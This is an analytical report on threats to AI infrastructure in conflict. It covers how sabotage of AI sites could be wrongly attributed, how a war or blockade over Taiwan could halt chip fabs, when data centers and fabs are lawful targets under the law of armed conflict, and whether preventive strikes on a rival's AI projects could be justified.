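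Suppose a manufacturing fault sets fire to a large transformer at an American AI campus during a crisis over Taiwan. Investigators search the local utility's network and find Chinese hackers there, as they did in the Volt Typhoon cases. The hackers had nothing to do with the fire, but their presence looks like proof that they caused it. If hackers were inside 30% of utilities, investigators would find them after about 30% of accidental failures. The president might have to decide within days whether to retaliate, while a full investigation takes months. If the United States retaliated, China, knowing it had not caused the fire, might conclude that the Americans had started a war.

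Officials have made similar mistakes before. In February 1998, as the United States prepared for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into American military computers and some officials suspected Iraq. The culprits were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. In 2011 an Illinois intelligence center reported that hackers using a Russian internet address had destroyed a water pump. Federal investigators found no evidence of an attack, and learned that a contractor had logged in from Russia while on vacation.

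An attacker may also try to get another country blamed. When Russian hackers disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, they planted clues that pointed to North Korea. A third country could attack an AI company in the same way, hoping to set the United States and China against each other.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) identifies the lack of a clear American strategy for deterring attacks on AI as a significant gap. It recommends detailed, mostly secret rules for officials and a less specific public warning. Harris and Harris want AI sites secure enough that any successful attack can be traced, so that the threat of retaliation is credible. Both proposals depend on reliably identifying the attacker. A promise of rapid retaliation might discourage sabotage, but it would leave investigators less time to rule out an accident.

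## Chip factories in a war over Taiwan

China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. A war there could shut down the factories that make nearly all leading AI chips, even if no missile struck them. Some analysts think this fragility protects Taiwan, because an invader could not expect to capture a working chip industry. Others doubt that it would deter China.

### Why a fab can stop without being hit

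A leading-edge fab takes months to turn a blank wafer into finished chips, adding one thin layer after another. Dust can ruin a wafer at any stage. The strictest class of clean room allows no more than ten particles of 0.1 microns or larger per cubic meter of air. The machines must also line up each layer with the ones below it to within a few nanometers, so even slight vibration can throw off the alignment.

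Earthquakes are the best evidence of how fabs respond to shaking. When a magnitude 6.4 earthquake hit Taiwan in January 2025, TSMC evacuated its central and southern sites and halted production. Up to 20,000 unfinished wafers may have been affected, according to Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers*. That is more than a quarter of what an average advanced fab can process in a month. TSMC (2025) reported no structural damage but estimated its loss at NT$5.3 billion (about $160 million) after insurance. Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Estimates TWD 127.7 Billion Damage from Taiwan Earthquake* reports that an earthquake in April 2024 cost the company NT$3 billion, even though the power stayed on and the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines were unharmed.

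These losses were small for TSMC. The 2025 loss was less than 2% of its revenue for that month, and TrendForce's *TSMC Expects Q1 Revenue at Lower End of Guidance due to Earthquake* (2025) says production was back to normal within days. A few minutes of shaking can waste weeks of work, but a fab recovers quickly if its building and machines are intact. In a war, nearby explosions might keep interrupting that recovery.

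Fabs also need electricity day and night, but a short blackout on the island does not always harm them. In August 2017, workers accidentally shut off the gas to a power plant and parts of Taiwan lost power, but TSMC reported no impact, according to Insurance Journal (2017). Oxford Economics expects that in a long shortage, giving fabs priority for electricity would protect them at first, but chip production would eventually fall.

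Imported materials are another weak point. Fabs use helium for cooling and detecting leaks, and it has no practical substitute at scale. Taiwan bought about 86% of its helium from Qatar in 2025, according to *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (Simorre, 2026), a study for the French research institute Ifri.

A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the EUV machines, which cost more than €200 million each. Bangkok Post reports that the machines need regular servicing and updates. A fab cut off from ASML would gradually lose the ability to make its most advanced chips, whoever controlled it.

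Replacing a destroyed fab would take years. TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024, in peacetime and with its suppliers' full support. If a war destroyed several fabs at once, the replacements would all need machines from the same few suppliers.

### Ukrainian strikes on Russian chip plants

No country has bombed a leading-edge fab. The nearest wartime evidence comes from Russia, where Ukraine has attacked factories that make chips for missiles.

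The best-documented case is Kremniy El in Bryansk, the second-largest supplier of microelectronics to Russia's Defense Ministry. Six drone attacks since 2022 had not critically damaged it. On March 10, 2026, Ukraine hit it with Storm Shadow cruise missiles. Tsybulska's *Ukraine used Storm Shadow to strike Russia's most irreplaceable weapons factory* cites satellite images showing at least five hits on the main production building. The strike killed six or seven people and injured 42.

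Ukraine's General Staff expected production at the plant to stop for about six months, according to OSW's *Ukraine launches massed drone attacks on Russia. Day 1483 of the war* (2026), while analysts at Defence Express spoke of repairs taking years. A Ukrainian-aligned partisan group later said that production was still halted and that Russia was rushing to restore it, according to Ukrinform's *Russian plant 'Kremniy El' still not resumed production after strike*. On July 7, Ukraine's General Staff announced another strike on the plant. Ukraine presumably thought that Russia had restarted some production or might do so soon, which would be hard to reconcile with claims in March that the plant was effectively destroyed.

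Ukraine has attacked other Russian plants since then. In June it hit the Voronezh Semiconductor Device Plant, which describes itself as one of Russia's largest silicon foundries. The regional governor confirmed severe damage and at least five deaths (The Moscow Times, 2026, *Ukraine Strikes Electronics Plant in Voronezh, Killing At Least 5*). In October, missiles reportedly struck the Proton plant in Oryol, which makes components for Iskander missiles (Murdoch, 2026, *Russian plant supplying components for Iskander missiles reportedly struck*). The Moscow Times' Russian service reported another strike on an electronics plant in Oryol on November 7.

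Russian chip plants and TSMC's fabs both depend on clean rooms and on specialized machines and staff, but TSMC's technology is far more advanced. Russia's Kremniy El made 500-nanometer chips, a standard the world's leading firms reached in the 1990s, while TSMC now makes 2-nanometer ones. A leading-edge fab tolerates less dust and vibration, so a smaller shock would probably stop it.

TSMC could buy replacements for damaged machines more easily than Kremniy El can, if Taiwan were still open to trade. Sanctions prevent Russia from ordering new Western equipment, and some of Kremniy El's Soviet-era machines came from manufacturers that no longer exist.

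Losing Kremniy El also mattered less than losing a leading-edge fab would. Russia had stocks of missile components, could smuggle in foreign chips and could shift some of the work to another plant, Mikron. AI developers would have far fewer alternatives, though they too could rely for a while on chips made earlier.

### How long a fab outage takes to affect AI

Destroying a data center removes compute immediately. Destroying a fab stops future chips, while those already installed keep working.

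Suppose all the fabs making AI chips stop on the same day, when the world has 100 units of AI compute. Until then, both this total and the computing power of the chips delivered each quarter had been doubling every nine months, which is close to the recent pace. Another three months' worth of chips have already left the fabs and are being packaged, shipped and installed, and no old chips wear out. The table compares the planned total with two cases. In one, no more chips are made. In the other, undamaged fabs elsewhere supply 30% of the planned additions, which is about the share of its newest capacity that TSMC eventually plans to have in Arizona.

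| Months after the fabs stop | Planned compute | No further chips | Other fabs supply 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 126 | 126 | 126 |
| 6 | 159 | 126 | 136 |
| 12 | 252 | 126 | 164 |
| 24 | 635 | 126 | 279 |

Losing Taiwan's chip factories would not affect the world's compute for the first three months. After a year with no further chips, the world would have half the compute it had planned, and after two years a fifth. To halve compute at once, an attacker would have to destroy half of the world's AI data centers.

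Losing the fabs would hardly affect the AI systems used in a war lasting a few weeks. The damage would come in the following years, from a shortage of new chips. Restarting the fabs would not end the shortage immediately, because the first new wafers would need months of processing before anyone could install the chips.

Prices and priorities would change much sooner. AI companies would expect the shortage and compete for the remaining chips, and governments might take some for military use. Existing data centers would also become more valuable because their owners could no longer replace them.

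### The silicon shield

The idea that Taiwan's chip industry deters an invasion is known as the "silicon shield". It rests on four premises:

1. China needs chips that it can get only from Taiwan.
2. An invasion would stop the fabs, and China could not restart them.
3. China's leaders understand this.
4. They care more about keeping the chips than about taking Taiwan.

The second premise is the best supported. Even if Chinese troops captured the fabs undamaged, China would need TSMC's engineers, a steady supply of power and materials, and ASML's help with the machines to run them. ASML could refuse to help, and many engineers might flee or refuse to work.

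China still needs Taiwanese chips, but that need may be shrinking. China has about a quarter of Taiwan's capacity for advanced logic chips, according to the OECD figures, and the Netherlands bars ASML from selling it EUV machines. Chinese companies also buy Taiwanese chips for many products besides AI. But export controls that slow China's AI development may also weaken the silicon shield, because the more chips Western governments stop China from buying, the less it would lose if the fabs stopped.

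The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, points out that a deterrent must be severe and credible, which is hard to achieve because Chinese leaders value Taiwan so highly. A government prepared to lose thousands of soldiers and much of its foreign trade might also accept a chip shortage.

The fact that China has not invaded Taiwan is weak evidence that the island's chip industry protects it from invasion. China also did not invade in the decades before Taiwan made advanced chips. At the launch of a war-gaming study, Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, warned against crediting a strategy with preventing an attack just because none has happened.

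A second version of the argument is that the United States and its allies have a stronger reason to defend Taiwan if they need its chips. This version doesn't depend on China needing the chips, but it weakens as TSMC moves production to Arizona.

### Threatening to destroy the fabs

McKinney and Harris (2021), in *Broken Nest*, an article in the US Army War College's journal, propose using the fabs' vulnerability as an explicit threat to deter China from invading. They argue that the American threat to fight for Taiwan is losing credibility as China's military grows. A Chinese analyst with naval connections told them that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond.

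The proposed strategy is to make China expect that even a successful invasion would leave it worse off. Taiwan would plan to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded, perhaps with a mechanism triggered automatically once the invasion was confirmed. The United States and its allies would plan to evacuate the engineers and prepare sanctions on chip exports to China. Taiwan could also threaten to fire missiles at China's own fabs.

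Under the proposal, Washington would also state clearly that it does not support independent statehood for Taiwan, so that China could tolerate the present situation more easily. McKinney and Harris concede that no single punishment on their list would deter an invasion, but they think several together might.

The automatic mechanism is meant to make the threat credible. Once Chinese troops had landed, the threat would have failed and Taiwan would gain little by destroying its most valuable industry, so China might expect Taiwan to back down. An automatic system would remove the option of backing down, but it could also be triggered by a false alarm, and someone would have to decide in advance whether a blockade or the seizure of a small island counted as an invasion.

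McKinney and Harris cite a precedent from the Second World War, when Sweden threatened to destroy its iron ore mines if Germany invaded. Germany was buying that ore and needed it for its war industry. Taiwan's threat would have the same force only if China depended on TSMC as heavily as Germany did on Swedish ore.

The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, a reply to the article, argues that destroying TSMC would help China, because Taiwan's armed forces need advanced chips for their missiles and the island would weaken its defense during a war. The reply argues for a chip embargo instead, which would deny China the chips and leave the fabs standing.

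Taiwanese officials have rejected the idea too. In 2022 Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told legislators there was no need to blow up TSMC, because it could not produce advanced chips without foreign equipment such as ASML's. In 2023, after an American congressman suggested threatening to destroy the company, Defense Minister Chiu Kuo-cheng said Taiwan's armed forces would not tolerate it. McKinney and Harris expected the Taiwanese to have grave concerns, but thought carrying out the threat would hurt them far less than a great-power war.

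Chen's objection is the strongest. If the fabs would stop working in any invasion, blowing them up would do little more to stop China from using them. It would mainly make the loss longer and harder to reverse, and that loss would fall hardest on the people of Taiwan and on the foreign customers whose help Taiwan would need.

A remote shut-off could deny China the fabs without explosives. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable chip-making machines if China invaded (South China Morning Post, *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*). ASML had reassured the Dutch government that it could do this. ASML declined to comment when TNW (2024) asked.

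If the report is right, a threat to shut off the machines is more credible than a threat of demolition, because the companies could disable the machines without destroying them and might be able to turn them back on after the war. But the threat would deter China only if China wanted the fabs.

### Whether China would refrain, accept or welcome the loss

China would be most likely to avoid a war over Taiwan if its leaders put economic growth first. McKinney and Harris note that only 6% of the chips used in China in 2020 were made there. China has expanded its chip industry since then, but a sudden loss of Taiwanese chips would still hurt its electronics manufacturers, and a worldwide shortage would reduce demand for its exports.

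China might accept the loss of the fabs if it attacked for political reasons, such as a move by Taiwan toward formal independence. Further threats to the fabs would then do little to change its decision.

In a few circumstances, China might even welcome the loss of TSMC's factories. The United States has roughly seven times as much AI compute as China, but it depends more on TSMC for new AI chips, while China makes some of its own. If American compute stopped growing and China's doubled every year, China would catch up in a little under three years. A Chinese leader who believed that the AI race would decide the future balance of power, and that China was losing it, might find that attractive.

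The calculation rests on assumptions that are very favorable to China. It assumes that Chinese fabs could double the country's compute every year during a war, even though sanctions would probably be much tighter. It also leaves out the chips that TSMC's Arizona fabs would keep making for American companies. And the United States might respond by attacking China's fabs, so a Chinese government could not count on being the only one with new chips.

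The silicon shield may be weakest when Taiwan needs it most. China would have the least to lose if it had its own supply of chips, or if it had fallen so far behind in AI that halting everyone's progress seemed better than continuing to compete. No public evidence shows that Chinese leaders think this way.

### A blockade as an attack without explosives

China could also stop Taiwan's fabs by cutting off their energy. Taiwan imports about 96% of its energy. Natural gas generates 48% of its electricity and coal another 35%, according to *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan’s Unique Energy Security Challenge*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Taiwan stores enough gas for 11 or 12 days and enough coal for about 40. It closed its last nuclear reactor in May 2025 and could not restart one before 2028.

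CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) summarizes 26 CSIS war games of a blockade of Taiwan set in 2028. The researchers first calculated that if no ships got through and Taiwan made no special preparations, its coal would run out by the ninth week and electricity production would fall to 20% of normal, enough only for emergency services. All manufacturing, including chipmaking, would then stop, according to Defense News (2025).

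Taiwan's government could not easily keep the fabs fully powered during such a shortage. TSMC alone uses about 9% of the island's electricity. If generation fell to a fifth of its normal level, running TSMC's fabs at full power would take about 45% of the remaining supply.

Even under more hopeful estimates of Taiwan's endurance, its chip factories might have to close. Domino Theory describes a model in which renewable energy and stored fuel supply about a third of Taiwan's normal electricity for a year. That would be enough if wartime demand fell by 70%, which the model's creator thinks is possible. But a cut that deep would almost certainly require closing many factories, and fabs could be among them even if hospitals and water pumps kept running.

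The war with Iran in 2026 partly tested how Taiwan would cope with losing gas imports. Qatar had supplied 34% of Taiwan's gas, but Iranian attacks damaged Qatar's export plants and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz nearly stopped. Taiwan bought gas from other countries and received some cargoes meant for Japan and South Korea. Simorre reports that Taiwan's state energy company expected to pay an extra $6.5 billion for gas and oil by the summer. In May the government said there had been no electricity shortages, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September* (2026).

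Helium supplies also lasted. TSMC told Simorre in April that it saw no significant impact at that stage. Taiwan's chipmakers bought more helium from North America, and TSMC had expanded its recycling after earlier shortages, recovering up to 80 or 90% of the gas. Smaller chipmakers, many without recycling equipment, faced delays and much higher costs.

The crisis showed that Taiwan can replace a large supplier when friendly countries cooperate and ships can reach its ports. In a blockade, gas from Australia or the United States would be no easier to deliver than gas from Qatar. Taiwan also has no land borders, so it could not import electricity from its neighbors as Ukraine has done.

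Military help could keep the power on, but with heavy losses. In one CSIS game, American and Taiwanese convoys restored electricity from 35% of its normal level to 100% within 20 weeks. More than a hundred merchant ships were lost, and each side lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships. Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues (2026) warn in *Out of Ammo* that the war with Iran has severely depleted American stocks of the munitions such a fight would require. If China also bombed the power grid, convoys would help much less.

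CSIS concludes that a blockade would be expensive and risky for China too, since it could grow into a larger war. China might try to lower that risk by starting with a quarantine, in which its coast guard stops and inspects ships. Unlike a blockade, a quarantine is not an act of war, according to Swift, and China could present it as ordinary law enforcement in its own territory.

A blockade would also affect AI slowly. If the fabs kept running until the ninth week and another three months' worth of chips were already on the way to customers, AI developers would not run short for about five months. That would leave time to negotiate while the fabs were still standing, and China could offer to let the fuel through in return for concessions. Beijing made a milder offer during the Hormuz crisis, when it said unification would solve Taiwan's shortages of gas, oil and electricity.

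## When a data center, power plant or chip factory is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict divides objects into military objectives, which a warring state may attack within limits, and civilian objects, which it may not. It has no separate category for "dual-use" objects, a common term for facilities that serve both civilians and armed forces. Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at West Point, explain in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) that a facility loses its civilian status once it meets the test for a military objective, even if civilians still use it.

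### The test for a military objective

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets two conditions:

1. The object makes an "effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use.
2. Destroying, capturing or disabling it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a "definite military advantage".

An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralization would offer a definite military advantage at the time. A warplane meets the first condition by its nature, and a bridge may meet it by its location if it lies on an army's supply route. Data centers, power plants and chip factories usually meet it only by their use, meaning what they do now, or their purpose, meaning what the enemy intends to do with them.

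The first condition is fairly easy to meet. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a data center that processes military intelligence or helps to plan operations clearly meets it, while one that only stores personnel records for park rangers does not. The second condition excludes more targets because the advantage must be concrete and military, as the legal scholar Michael Schmitt writes in Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*. Damaging the enemy's economy, frightening its people or pushing its government to negotiate does not count. Iran therefore had no lawful reason to strike Amazon's data centers if its only aim was to scare investors away from the Gulf.

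An attacker has to judge separately whether each object is a lawful target. *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* (Davit Khachatryan, Lieber Institute, 2026) applies this rule to Ukraine's strikes on more than 20 warehouses of Russia's largest online retailer. Proof that one warehouse forwarded drone parts to the army would justify attacking that warehouse, but not the company's other sites. By the same reasoning, Amazon's contracts with the American military do not make every Amazon data center a lawful target.

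The prevailing view is that an attacker who doubts whether an object is civilian must presume that it is. This undermines Iran's explanation that it struck the Bahrain site to learn whether the site supported enemy forces, because an attacker has to establish that before striking.

Two more rules apply even to a military objective. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Under the rule of precautions, the attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, for example by striking when few people are in the building. No formula defines "excessive", so a commander has to judge it before the attack from the information reasonably available.

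### Where treaty and custom differ

Additional Protocol I binds Russia, Ukraine, China, the UAE, Bahrain and most European states. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined it, but they are still subject to customary law, the rules that bind every state because states generally follow them as law. Customary law includes the definition of a military objective and the rules on proportionality and precautions, so a data center's status rarely depends on which states have joined the treaty. In a war between the United States and China, these rules would apply as customary law.

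The treaty and customary law differ on reprisals, which are unlawful acts that a state commits to make its enemy stop breaking the law. The treaty bans reprisals against civilian objects. The United States disputes that customary law also bans them, though even customary law allows them only under strict conditions, such as a prior warning. DIESL's *Data centre warfare* (2026) reports that Kyiv described its strikes on Yandex as retaliation for Russian attacks. Ukraine is a party to the treaty, so it cannot justify the strikes as retaliation, and each data center had to be a military objective.

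### When an army shares a civilian cloud

Most lawyers treat a building as a single object, so if an army uses even a few racks in a data center, the whole building can become a military objective. Schmitt takes the minority view that the rest of the building stays civilian if the attacker can identify the military part and strike only that. Separate buildings each have their own status. On a campus of ten buildings, military use of one would not make the other nine lawful targets, though a chiller plant or substation serving all ten might become a lawful target.

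Lawyers also disagree about whether an attacker must weigh damage to the civilian parts of a building that the army shares, if it cannot strike them separately. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that it must, while the United States and Israel hold that it doesn't have to. If 5% of a building's servers did military work, the American view would let the attacker ignore the loss of the other 95%, but the attacker would still have to weigh injuries to the staff and harm outside the building.

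Moffet and Travers (2026) go further than the ICRC in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*. They argue that bombing a shared data center may be indiscriminate, and so unlawful, because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers.

Spare capacity raises another dispute. If an army keeps the same data in several places, destroying one copy may cost it nothing.

- Just Security's analysis of the Amazon strikes finds that the attack would still offer a definite advantage, but a small one that could justify little civilian harm.
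- Alcala and Nasu think it might offer no sufficient advantage, so the site might not be a lawful target at all.
- UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, holds that backups elsewhere should not affect the assessment.

AI inference is easy to move. If other sites can take over all of a data center's inference, it is hard to see what definite military advantage a strike on it would offer.

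The defending state must also take feasible steps to keep civilians and civilian objects away from military targets. South Korea, for instance, has a separate data center for its defense ministry, and Amazon makes self-contained data centers for the American military. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, point out that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers may determine the risks to civilians in war. Even if a government mixes civilian objects with military targets, its enemy must still respect proportionality.

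### Supporting the economy behind a war

The United States interprets "military action" more broadly than most states do. Its interpretation covers objects that help an enemy sustain a war, such as oil facilities whose exports pay for weapons. Most states and legal commentators reject this interpretation because almost any business helps pay for a war through its taxes.

Casey Biggerstaff, an American military lawyer, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* (2026) that the United States does not treat every source of revenue as a lawful target. Each extra step between an object and the fighting makes the military advantage of attacking it less certain. But Biggerstaff argues that an attacker can sometimes trace the money to the war effort, especially when an army depends heavily on one source. Ukraine's security service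 says that oil provides about 90% of Russia's defense budget.

No AI company pays for a war on that scale. A stronger argument for attacking AI sites would be that they keep weapons factories or military logistics running, which could count as direct support even under the narrower view. The broad American view may also work against the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute and so would have the most targets for a rival that adopted the same view.

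### Lost data and failed services

States have not agreed whether data is an "object" that the law protects. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026) found only 11 states with a published position. Seven regard data as an object, and two want further study. The other two, Israel and Denmark, hold that an object is something people can see and touch, so they do not regard data as one.

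If a missile destroys servers, the attacker must count them as damage whether or not data is legally an object. States disagree about whether the attacker must also weigh the loss of the data stored on them. Customers in Bahrain lost data that they had stored nowhere else, a loss that would count under the French or German view, but not alone under Israel's. If data is an object, a military AI model could itself be a lawful target.

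States disagree about which cyber operations count as "attacks". Of the 24 that discuss the question, 12 do not require physical damage and count at least some operations that merely disable a system. Six are undecided, and the other six require physical harm or something equivalent. Under this narrower definition, hackers who shut down a data center without damaging it would not have to apply the proportionality rule, though the data center would still have to be a military objective.

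Attackers must also weigh harm that reaches civilians indirectly, if they can foresee it:

- **Hospitals:** Deaths or illness caused by the loss of medical systems count.
- **Payments:** Being unable to use a bank account does not count unless it leads to physical harm, such as severe hunger.
- **Water:** Illness from failed pumps or treatment plants counts. Water systems also have special protection as objects that civilians need to survive.

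It is unsettled whether the failure of a civilian service counts as harm when nobody is hurt. Indirect effects are also hard to foresee. According to DIESL, the Yandex outages affected glucose monitors, which few people would have expected from a strike on an internet company. Future attackers will find it harder to claim that they could not have foreseen such effects.

### Four sites under the test

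Suppose an army uses part of a commercial data center to find targets in drone video. If its enemy has reliable evidence of this, most lawyers would consider the building a military objective. Whether an attack would be proportionate would then depend on what the other customers use the building for. If they mainly stream films, an attack might well be lawful. It would be much harder to justify if the building ran ambulance dispatch and the army could move its work elsewhere within an hour. The evidence also has to be current, because a site returns to civilian status when military use ends and there is no good reason to expect it to resume.

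A laboratory's training site with no military customer does not qualify as a target by its use, so an attacker would have to rely on its purpose, meaning its intended future use. Alcala and Nasu think that some data centers may qualify before any military use, because of a contract or because their exceptional computing power would be valuable to an army. Schmitt requires evidence that the enemy will use the site, not just that the site would be suitable. By that standard the training site is protected unless, for example, the government has ordered the laboratory to hand over its compute for military work.

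Even if the site met the first condition, the military advantage of attacking it might be too uncertain, because a half-trained model may turn out badly or be finished only after the war. According to Just Security, having trained a model that an army now uses does not make a data center a target, but continuing to update that model for the army could.

A substation that supplies both homes and a data center may be a lawful target if the data center does military work, even though most of the electricity goes to homes. The Public International Law and Policy Group (2025) stresses that the military use must be specific and the gain definite. If the data center has its own turbines, cutting off the substation might give the attacker no military advantage. The attacker would also have to weigh foreseeable deaths from lost heat, water and hospital power. If striking the data center directly offered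 a similar advantage with less danger to civilians, the attacker would have to do that instead. An attack on a substation that supplies only the data center would be easier to justify.

**A fab in a third country supplying both sides.** If the fab is in a neutral country, the law of neutrality protects that country's territory. Under a 1907 Hague convention, a neutral state does not have to stop its companies from selling goods to the warring parties, so the sales do not end its neutrality. Bombing the fab would be a use of force against a country outside the war, whatever the chips were for. UNIDIR warns of a similar danger with cloud computing, since an army may store data in a neutral state and an enemy may be tempted to strike it there.

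If the country had joined the war, the ordinary test would apply. A plant that makes chips for missiles, as Russia's Kremniy El does, would easily qualify. A fab that mostly supplies phones and commercial data centers would be a harder case, and an attacker might have to rely on the American war-sustaining argument. An attacker that also got chips from the fab would have a practical reason to spare it, but no legal duty to do so.

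The same definition of a military objective would apply in a war over Taiwan even if China called it an internal matter, because customary international law extends the definition to civil wars. China might be able to justify striking a TSMC fab by showing that the fab made chips for Taiwan's weapons, but a wish to slow American AI companies would not be enough.

### Data centers beside nuclear power plants

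Some companies place data centers next to nuclear plants for a steady supply of electricity. Amazon, for example, has a campus beside the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. Article 56 of Additional Protocol I generally forbids attacks on a nuclear power plant, even one that is a military objective, if they could release radiation and cause severe civilian losses. This protection ends only if the plant gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support.

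The article also covers military objectives near the plant. An attacker may not strike a neighboring data center if doing so could cause such a release, for instance by disrupting the plant's cooling. A precise strike that posed no such danger would still be lawful if the data center met the ordinary test. States that have joined the treaty must also try to avoid placing military objectives near nuclear plants, so they should not put one there to shield it from attack.

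This protection is weaker for American sites because the United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I. Schmitt notes that customary law requires only "particular care" in attacks on nuclear power plants.

### What lawyers concluded about the strikes of 2026

Most legal assessments of Iran's attacks on Amazon are critical, but they differ in how certain they are. Moffet and Travers call the attacks likely war crimes. Vincent Boulanin, a researcher on military technology, told Euronews (2026) that the sites were very likely purely civilian, which would make the attack unlawful. Just Security's more cautious analysis finds that the strikes broke the law if the sites had no current or almost certain future military use, but that there isn't enough public information to settle the question.

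Some evidence favors Amazon. The United States requires cloud companies to keep military data on American territory or bases unless an official authorizes otherwise. Any military use of the Gulf sites would therefore more likely have involved running AI close to the fighting than storing secret files.

American and Israeli forces also bombed at least two data centers in Tehran in early March, according to Moffet and Travers, who found too little information to judge whether those strikes were lawful. Georgia Tech reports that a missile, apparently American or Israeli, also hit a data center of the state-run Bank Sepah on March 11.

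If two Kyiv data centers served Ukraine's Defense Ministry, as Russia claims, they were probably military objectives, but that would not justify strikes on the other data centers. Ukraine's attacks on Yandex, Sberbank and VKontakte raise the same issue, since most states do not consider a company's importance to the Russian economy enough to make it a lawful target. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) cites a conservative count of 27 attacks on data centers by October 17. A court would have to examine each attack separately, including what the attacker knew beforehand.

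### The arrest warrants over Ukraine's grid

The most important court action on attacks against infrastructure is a set of four arrest warrants that the International Criminal Court (ICC) issued in 2024 over missile strikes on Ukrainian power plants and substations between October 2022 and March 2023. In March the court issued warrants for Sergei Kobylash, who had commanded Russia's long-range bombers, and Viktor Sokolov, who had commanded its Black Sea Fleet. In June it added Sergei Shoigu, the former defense minister, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff.

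The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the four men were responsible for the war crimes of directing attacks at civilian objects and causing clearly excessive civilian harm. They also cited inhumane acts as a crime against humanity. The charge of excessive harm is the most relevant to dual-use sites. The judges reasoned that even if some installations were military objectives, the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive compared with the military advantage.

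Russia says it attacks targets linked to Ukraine's military, a claim Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov repeated in early 2026, according to the Star Tribune. The warrants are accusations, not convictions, and Russia does not recognize the court's jurisdiction. A state may still attack a power grid if this directly affects a valid military target and does not cause excessive civilian casualties, according to David Crane, a former international prosecutor quoted in Newsday. Crane thought Russia's widespread strikes fell far short of that standard.

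### Whether stopping a rival's AI project could be self-defense

The law of targeting is separate from the law on when a state may use force at all, so a strike can be legal under one and illegal under the other. A state acting in lawful self-defense is still forbidden to bomb a civilian data center, and an aggressor that bombs a military one may be complying with the law of targeting.

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other, except in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization. Article 51 recognizes self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments also accept a right to act first against an imminent attack. The traditional standard for acting first comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a ship that British forces destroyed in American waters in 1837. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that the need for self-defense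 must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

A pre-emptive attack, made because the enemy seems about to strike, might meet that standard, but a preventive attack, made to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, does not. Training a powerful AI model is not an armed attack, and a rival might never use the finished model to attack anyone.

The best legal argument for a preventive strike relies on a looser definition of "imminent". In 2017 Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said that governments should consider the likely scale of an attack and whether they would have another chance to stop it. A government might argue that it could not defend itself against a rival's superintelligence, so its last chance to act would come before the training run ended. But those factors apply to an expected attack, and Britain rejects force against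 more remote threats. Without evidence of a planned attack, the argument would let any country bomb a competitor's laboratory, and rivals could use it against the country that made it.

The closest precedent for such a strike is Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981. Israel claimed self-defense because it believed that Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. The self-defense claim would usually be weaker for a strike on an AI project, because the same model could have thousands of civilian uses.

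Sabotage through a cyber operation can also be an illegal use of force if it destroys equipment. The Tallinn Manual, a guide to the law of cyber operations, reports that some of its legal experts thought Stuxnet had done enough damage to count as an armed attack. A country whose AI data center was destroyed by a cyber operation might therefore have the right to use force in self-defense.

The Security Council can authorize force against a threat that has not yet become an attack. In 2004 a UN panel recommended that states with good evidence for preventive action present that evidence to the Council instead of acting alone. But the United States and China can each veto a resolution, so the Council is very unlikely to approve an attack on either country's AI projects.

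## Preventive attacks to stop a rival's AI lead

A preventive attack targets a threat that is not yet imminent, unlike a pre-emptive one. International law almost never permits preventive attacks, but governments have made them, and a race to build very powerful AI could give the United States or China a reason to consider one. Leaders who expected a rival's AI to put their country permanently at the rival's mercy might think it safer to destroy the rival's data centers than to wait.

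The motive for preventive attack is older than AI. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

### Why a stronger rival's promises carry little weight

War harms both sides, so two states that agree on who would probably win should both prefer a settlement that gives them roughly the same result without the fighting. Fearon argues that they sometimes fail to reach one partly because of a commitment problem. No court or police force can make a state keep its word, so a deal that suits both sides today may fail if one of them will later gain by breaking it.

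Suppose one state is rising and the other declining. The rising state would rather avoid a war now, while it might lose, so it promises not to make new demands once it is ahead. The declining state can't rely on that promise, because after the balance has shifted, the rising state can demand more, and the declining state will give way because fighting would be even worse. The declining state may therefore decide to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

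A preventive attack can happen even if neither state is greedy, secretive or mistaken. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. In an AI race, Chinese leaders might think an American attack unlikely but still expect a far stronger United States to dictate terms over Taiwan or trade.

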